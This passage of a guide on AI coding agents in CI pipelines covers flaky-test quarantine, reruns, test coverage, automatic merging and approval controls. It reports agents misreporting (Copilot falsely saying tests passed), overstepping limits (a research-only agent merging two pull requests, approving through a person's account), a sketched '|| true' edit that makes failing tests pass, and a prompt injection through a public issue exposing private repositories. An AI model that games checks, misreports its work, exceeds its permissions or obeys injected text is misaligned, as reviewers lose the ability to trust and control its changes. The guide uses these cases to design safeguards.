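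The quarantine process handles flaky tests well but doesn't fix other causes of failure. In March 2024, 89% of the pipelines on GitLab's main branch succeeded. GitLab assumed the rate could reach 99% without flaky tests, and estimated that flaky tests contributed to at least 30% of the failures. Removing only that 30% would raise the success rate to about 92%. The rate would reach 99% only if flaky tests accounted for about nine in ten failures. Infrastructure faults may explain part of the gap between 92% and 99%, and quarantining tests wouldn't repair them.

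#### Put an end date on each quarantine

GitLab makes groups responsible for their quarantined tests but doesn't publish a deadline. Without a deadline, the list can keep growing. If ten tests enter quarantine each month and their owners resolve six, 48 remain after a year, and each may be the only test for some part of the product.

A limit of 30 days would be a reasonable start. On the last day, the test goes back to blocking merges unless its owner has removed it or asked for an extension and given a reason. The pipeline should keep running the test in the meantime and record the results, so the owner can see whether the failures have stopped or become constant. A flaky test that starts to fail every time has probably found a new regression.

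Before a team quarantines a test, it should check the grouped records to see whether unrelated jobs are failing with the same error. If they are, the team should not quarantine the test, because that will not fix a fault in a shared service. If the package server is timing out, for example, the next job to download a package will fail too, whichever tests are in quarantine.

### When a rerun is enough

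Most flaky failures aren't worth a ticket. When GitHub examined the history of its codebase, it found that most flaky tests had failed fewer than ten times, and only 0.4% had failed 100 times or more. GitHub decided that fixing every flaky test would be impractical.

GitLab's figures also support using reruns for ordinary noise. The company ran about 91,000 pipelines a month with an average of 0.015 retries each, or about 1,365 retries. At 23 minutes per retry, they cost $2,653 in machine time. An engineer who spent five minutes investigating each one would need about 114 hours a month, which would cost far more. For an isolated timeout, the agent should rerun the job without investigating.

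Keeping a record doesn't change that decision. It takes a few lines of text, and nobody has to read them until the group of failures reaches its limit. A team also needs the count to tell whether the noise is harmless, because one of the ten timeouts in week 1 looks the same in a log as one of the 320 in week 6.

A better reason for doubt is that the records may go unread. An OpenStack maintainer told Xiao and colleagues that the community once had tools for matching errors to known bugs and for tracking test results across projects. Contributors enjoyed building them, but too few people had time to maintain them or act on their output, and the tools fell into disrepair. Agents can now do much of the sorting and draft tickets, but somebody still has to fix the infrastructure faults.

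A team with little time could start with a weekly list of its five most common causes of first-run failures and how much each has changed since the previous week. In the package-server example, the list would show timeouts doubling every week.

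## What to review and what the agent may touch

A build can pass without running any of the lines the agent changed, so a passing build is a weak reason to merge a change that nobody has read. It is an even weaker reason if the agent can also edit the pipeline or approve its own work.

### How much of a change the tests run

Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests*, started with 4,882 pull requests by five coding agents, 532 in Java and 4,350 in Python. They measured coverage only for merged pull requests from repositories that they could build and that had at least ten such pull requests. That left 213 Java pull requests from 10 repositories and 1,664 Python ones from 34. They removed any test changes the agent had made, ran each project's full test suite and recorded which of the changed lines ran.

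The existing tests ran 61.5% of the changed lines in Java and only 27.0% in Python. In 1,079 of the Python pull requests (64.8%), they ran none of the changed lines. The agent could have written almost anything on the lines that never ran, and the tests would still have passed.

The Python figure may make test coverage look slightly worse than it is. Python runs a file's import statements when a test loads the file, but 58% of the imports that agents added never ran, so the tests often didn't load the changed file at all. Some of these files may be scripts or examples that nobody tests, and some test suites may not have run completely outside their usual pipelines. Dipongkor and colleagues also didn't measure human-written changes, which may be no better covered.

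Agents' tests often didn't increase coverage of the code the agents changed. Of the 605 Python pull requests that included test changes, only 136 (22.5%) increased coverage of the changed lines. Most of the others added new tests, but those tests ran different code. In Java, coverage improved in 23 of 64 such pull requests, though many of the rest already had full coverage.

Error handling was the least tested part of the code that agents added. Tests missed 81% of the lines added to error handlers in Python and 86% in Java, where there were only 43 such lines. This matters for flaky code because the fix is often a retry or an error handler that runs only when something goes wrong.

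The test that failed will usually run at least part of the fix, which gives repairs an advantage over other changes. But if the agent repairs the Java library's search index and also edits its shutdown routine, the search test may never run the shutdown edit.

*VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) provides weak evidence in the agents' favour. In 1,454 matched pairs of pull requests, the agents' changes showed signs of verification more often than people's did. But the tool used to measure this relied partly on a language model. Depending on the type of evidence, it agreed with human labels in only 4% to 60% of cases, below the 80% that Dautovi and Wu had required in advance.

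Before auto-merging a change, the pipeline should check that the tests ran the changed code, not only that they passed. A team could allow auto-merge only if the tests run every changed line. With existing tests alone, 73 of the 213 Java pull requests (34%) would have met that condition. A test can run a line without checking its result, but the rule would still catch changes that the tests never reached.

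Some agents can now fix a failing build and merge the change themselves. Anthropic's *Bringing automated preview, review, and merge to Claude Code on desktop* describes an optional setting that lets Claude merge once all checks pass. If auto-fix is also on, Claude can keep editing until the build is green and then merge, unless the repository requires a person's approval. Elastic avoided a similar situation by turning auto-merge off before each repair.

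### What people merge, and what needs fixing later

Many changes written by agents are merged into the main code without a passing build. Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, studied 6,337 merged pull requests in which the same developer had given an agent the task and merged the result. The data runs to August 2025 and covers GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. They ranked developers by how much each had written and reviewed in the project, and called roughly the top fifth core and the rest peripheral.

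| Checks on the merged change | Peripheral developers (5,319 merges) | Core developers (1,018 merges) |
|---|---|---|
| All passed | 43.1% | 51.2% |
| Failed | 20.0% | 16.5% |
| None ran | 19.1% | 11.2% |

About 39% of the peripheral developers' merges and 28% of the core developers' merges therefore had failed checks or no checks. The published figures don't account for another 18% and 21%, respectively, perhaps because some checks were skipped or cancelled.

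A failed check isn't always a reason to delay a merge, because the check may be optional or flaky, as with the PyTorch change that ezyang merged despite seven failures. In a less reassuring example from Cynthia and colleagues, a developer told Copilot that the build was failing, and Copilot wrongly replied that all the tests now passed. After several more attempts, the developer merged the change with two integration checks still failing.

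Human review doesn't reliably make up for missing checks. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found no recorded review on 61.4% of 33,596 pull requests by agents. Within the same repositories, though, agents' pull requests lacked a review less often than people's (28.9% compared with 34.5%). At least one person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's.

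The reviews differed, though. People were the only commenters on 8% of the reviewed pull requests by agents, compared with 25% of those by people. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a formatting error. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) examined 29,585 pull requests by agents and found that people still make nearly all the final merge decisions, but a person can merge a change without reading it.

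In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) took each merged pull request and searched the next 30 days for another one that was labelled as a fix and edited at least one of the same files. A language model then judged whether the later change repaired the earlier one. One of the researchers checked 60 of the model's positive verdicts and found that 54 were correct.

Of 2,012 merges by agents, 74 (3.68%) needed such a fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 merges by people (2.34%), a difference of about 13 per 1,000 merges. Within the same repositories, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a plausible range of 1.10 to 2.39 times.

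The true number of faults must be higher for both groups, since the method counts only faults that somebody noticed and repaired within a month. The gap could also have causes other than worse code. Agents may have had different tasks, and the agent that wrote the code also wrote about 70% of the fixes to it, so perhaps those faults were repaired sooner.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that, within a repository, merges with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a follow-up fix. A retry loop usually adds a commit with each repair attempt, so a reviewer should probably look more closely at a pull request that took five attempts. However, larger changes also tend to have more commits, which may explain part of the association.

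### The case for merging without a reviewer

Requiring a person to approve every change also has drawbacks. At Meta, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours has fallen as agents write more code, and trivial edits in a long queue may take up time that a reviewer needs for risky ones.

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of automatic merging so far. Meta's system, RADAR, reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. The changes came from agents, fixed scripts and human developers, and the paper doesn't report safety results for agents alone.

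For most agent-written changes, RADAR has three layers of checks:

- Fixed rules exclude open-source code, code involved in financial reporting, and agents or scripts that Meta hasn't approved for automatic merging.
- A model estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident. Only the safest half of changes qualify, or the safest fifth if the source has less of a record.
- A language model reads the code. It must be at least 8 out of 10 confident that every edit is safe, for example because it only removes unused code.

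Even after passing all three, a change waits for a set time so that a person can still reject it.

Meta's main coding agent works from saved prompts, each written for one kind of task, and Meta decides for each prompt whether its changes may merge automatically. To qualify, a prompt's changes must have caused no production incidents for 60 days, with few reverts and few rejections by reviewers. Meta also caps how many changes each prompt can merge per day. It excludes prompts with "test" in their names so that an agent can't change the testing system without a person seeing the change.

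RADAR's changes had one-third the revert rate of other changes and one-fiftieth the incident rate. Experts who examined the incidents apparently judged that a human reviewer would not have caught any of them. This is a serious argument for automatic merging, although it relies on the hindsight of people at the company that built the system.

The comparison of rates is much weaker evidence because RADAR selects changes that were already unlikely to cause trouble. In Adams and colleagues' example, flagging the riskiest 10% of changes catches 60% of those that cause incidents. A flagged change is then about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, before anyone decides who should review it.

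The rates may also be too favorable because Adams and colleagues calculated them over all the changes RADAR reviewed, not just those it merged. If the rest were never merged, the revert rate per merged change would be about half that of non-RADAR changes, and the incident rate about one thirty-first. The paper also reports a "330% reduction" in the median time to close a change, which is impossible as written. Presumably, changes with human review took several times as long.

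Meta's results support automatic merging for narrow kinds of change with a good record, at a company that releases changes gradually and can undo them quickly. A small team can use the same approach but will need time to build up a record. To be 95% confident that its agent's formatting fixes need repair less often than human merges do (2.34%), the team would need 127 merges in a row without a follow-up fix, or about six months at five merges a week.

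### Approvals that no person gave

An approval rule is useful only if a person controls the approving account. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes 12 weeks at Bashi AI, a startup that makes credit-analysis software and was preparing for a security audit. Manji, the technical lead, ran many Claude Code sessions at once, all through Manji's own GitHub account.

From 3 October, all 263 merges into the main branch, excluding the dependency bot's, had a passing check and an approval from someone other than the author. In 71 (27%), the only valid approval came from a Claude session using Manji's account. Manji had made some of these decisions and left others to Claude, but kept no record of which. An auditor reading GitHub's history would see 71 ordinary approvals by the technical lead.

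The same account could change the approval rule. On 29 September, in what Manji calls a deliberate exception, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged a pull request and restored the rule ten seconds later. The agents also didn't reliably follow limits in their instructions. In August, Manji told an agent to research a question and take no action, but it merged two pull requests.

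A rerun led to another failure on 1 October, when enforcement of the rule was off. After a rerun of a failed job, the merge script looked at the pull request's combined status instead of the required check on the latest commit. It treated the build as green and merged four pull requests. Three of them had failed the required test, and the fourth had no test run that started before the merge. The team has since changed the script to look up the required check, which any retry loop should do before it treats a rerun as a pass.

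Repairs can also make an approval out of date. If a developer approves a pull request and the agent then pushes another fix, nobody has approved the version that merges. GitHub can cancel approvals when new commits arrive. At Bashi AI, it did so 106 times, affecting 84 of 332 pull requests. Someone then has to approve the pull request again, which one engineer described as "close to zero effort" when the diff is unchanged.

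Manji recommends giving each agent its own account and requiring approval from a code owner, someone listed as responsible for the affected files. If the list contains only people, an agent can still comment but its approval won't count. Only people should be able to change the protection settings. Bashi AI hadn't yet tried this arrangement.

GitHub builds some of these limits into its own agent. According to GitHub, Copilot's cloud agent can push to only one branch and can't approve or merge a pull request. The developer who asked Copilot to open a pull request can't provide the required approval either, so somebody else has to review it.

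### When the change edits the pipeline itself

Agents don't often edit pipeline configuration. In *When AI Agents Touch CI/CD Configurations*, Ghaleb examined 711,923 file changes in agents' pull requests. Only 3.25% were to YAML files, which most CI services use for configuration, and about a third of those files belonged to a CI service. CI configuration therefore accounted for roughly 1.1% of the changes, not the 3.25% given in the paper's abstract.

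Completed workflow runs succeeded 75.59% of the time when the pull request edited the GitHub Actions configuration and 74.87% when it didn't, across 99,930 runs in total. The difference could easily be due to chance. Ghaleb concludes that agents' configuration changes are as reliable as their other code, but build success can't establish this, because the configuration edit may have changed what counts as success.

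Suppose an agent can't repair the Java library's search test and edits the pipeline instead:

```diff
 - name: Run tests
-  run: ./gradlew test
+  run: ./gradlew test || true
```

The last two words make the step succeed even if every test fails. The pipeline normally uses the configuration from the pull request, so the build passes at once and would appear as a success in Ghaleb's data. The agent could get a similar result by adding a condition that skips the test job, because GitHub's branch protection accepts a skipped required check, as Manji notes.

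Many pipeline edits are necessary. A job may need a newer version of Python, or more time because the test suite has grown. Where possible, the team should run the main branch's pipeline on the agent's new code, so that the code has to pass the old checks. If the old pipeline no longer works at all, a person has to read the edit and check that the same jobs and tests still run.

Reviewers don't seem especially suspicious of CI changes. Ghaleb found that 67.77% of pull requests with CI edits merged, compared with 71.80% of those without. Ehsani and colleagues found that pull requests whose main purpose was a CI or build change were among the most likely to merge.

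A tool can also prevent pipeline edits from reaching the branch. CodeRabbit's *Fix CI failures* describes a repair command that puts code fixes in a separate pull request but leaves out changes to CI and build configuration, lock files (which record the exact version of each dependency) and other dependency lists. If the agent flags one of those files as needing an edit, CodeRabbit lists it in a comment, and a person can make the change.

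This is a safe default, but it leaves more work for people. About a quarter of the failures in CI-Repair-Bench involved a dependency problem, and many of those would need an edit that CodeRabbit withholds. The list of protected files also has to include build scripts and test settings, because an agent that can't edit the YAML file could otherwise turn off the same tests in the script it runs.

### Secrets and untrusted text

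An agent's code can do harm before anyone merges it. Runners often hold credentials for downloading private packages, publishing releases or deploying the product. Any code that runs on a runner may be able to read its credentials, including a test the agent just wrote.

This is why Copilot's workflow runs wait by default until someone with write access approves them. GitHub added an option to skip approval in March 2026, because waiting for a person delays the test results that Copilot needs. GitHub warns that this may let unreviewed code gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets, and advises reviewers to look especially carefully at changes to the workflow directory.

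The approval step largely defeats the purpose of a retry loop. If a repair takes three attempts, someone has to approve three runs, and a loop that starts in the evening stops at its first push. A reasonable compromise is to let ordinary tests run automatically on the agent's branch with a read-only token and no secrets. Jobs that need secrets, such as a test deployment, can wait until a person has read the code.

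The agent's input needs limits as well. Besides the code, the agent may read issues, pull request descriptions and comments from strangers, and a test added by an outside contributor can print any text into the log. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) identifies two ways such text can cause harm. It can enter the agent's prompt and influence how the agent uses its tools, or it can pass through the agent's answer into a script that runs later.

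*GitInject* (2026) documents a test in which text in a public issue misled Cline, a coding agent running in CI, into exposing the owner's private repositories to anyone who could read the issue. The direct remedy is to let only the project's members and owners start the agent. A member may still ask it to work on a stranger's issue, so the agent's credentials should also give access only to the repository it is repairing.

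GitHub filters out comments from anyone without write access and removes hidden text before Copilot reads an issue. These filters don't stop an agent from overstepping on its own, as Manji's research agent did when it merged two pull requests.

### Rules for each kind of change

A rerun needs no new approval because the code is the same, but the pipeline should keep a record of the first failure. Formatting changes are the best candidates for automatic merging because the pipeline can run the project's formatter itself and check that the result is identical to the agent's edit. Similarly, when a script always makes the same kind of change, Meta reviews the script once instead of reviewing every change it makes.

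Routine dependency updates can also merge automatically if the first build passes and the tests use the dependency. If an agent has to edit code to make the new version work, a person should review the result. Adding a package is a bigger decision than updating one, because code from a new supplier will run on the team's machines.

For product code, human approval is the safer default until a particular kind of fix has a long enough track record. The table applies these rules to the Java library, using the limits from the earlier retry budget. The agent has its own account, can push only to the pull request's branch and never merges by itself. "Automatic" means that the repository may merge the change once all required checks pass.

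| Kind of change | Who approves | What the agent may write | When it must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun only | Nobody new; the approval of the original change still counts | Nothing in the repository, only an entry in the failure record | After two reruns of an unexplained test failure, or four after a network error before any test starts |
| Formatting | Automatic if the pipeline's formatter produces the same edit; otherwise the developer | Only the formatter's changes to files already in the pull request | If the check still fails or the edit changes anything else |
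| Product code | A person who knows the code | Source files related to the failure | After three repair attempts or 30 minutes, or if the test contradicts the specification |
| Tests | A person who knows what the code should do | New tests; edits to existing tests only as a separate proposal | If the build can pass only with a skipped or weaker test |
| Dependencies | Automatic for a routine update that passes without repair; otherwise a person | The version number, the lock file and any code the new version requires | If the fix needs an older version, a new package or a different package server |
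| Pipeline files | The person responsible for the pipeline, before the new version runs with secrets | A suggested edit in a comment, nothing on the branch | As soon as it finds that the repair needs such an edit |
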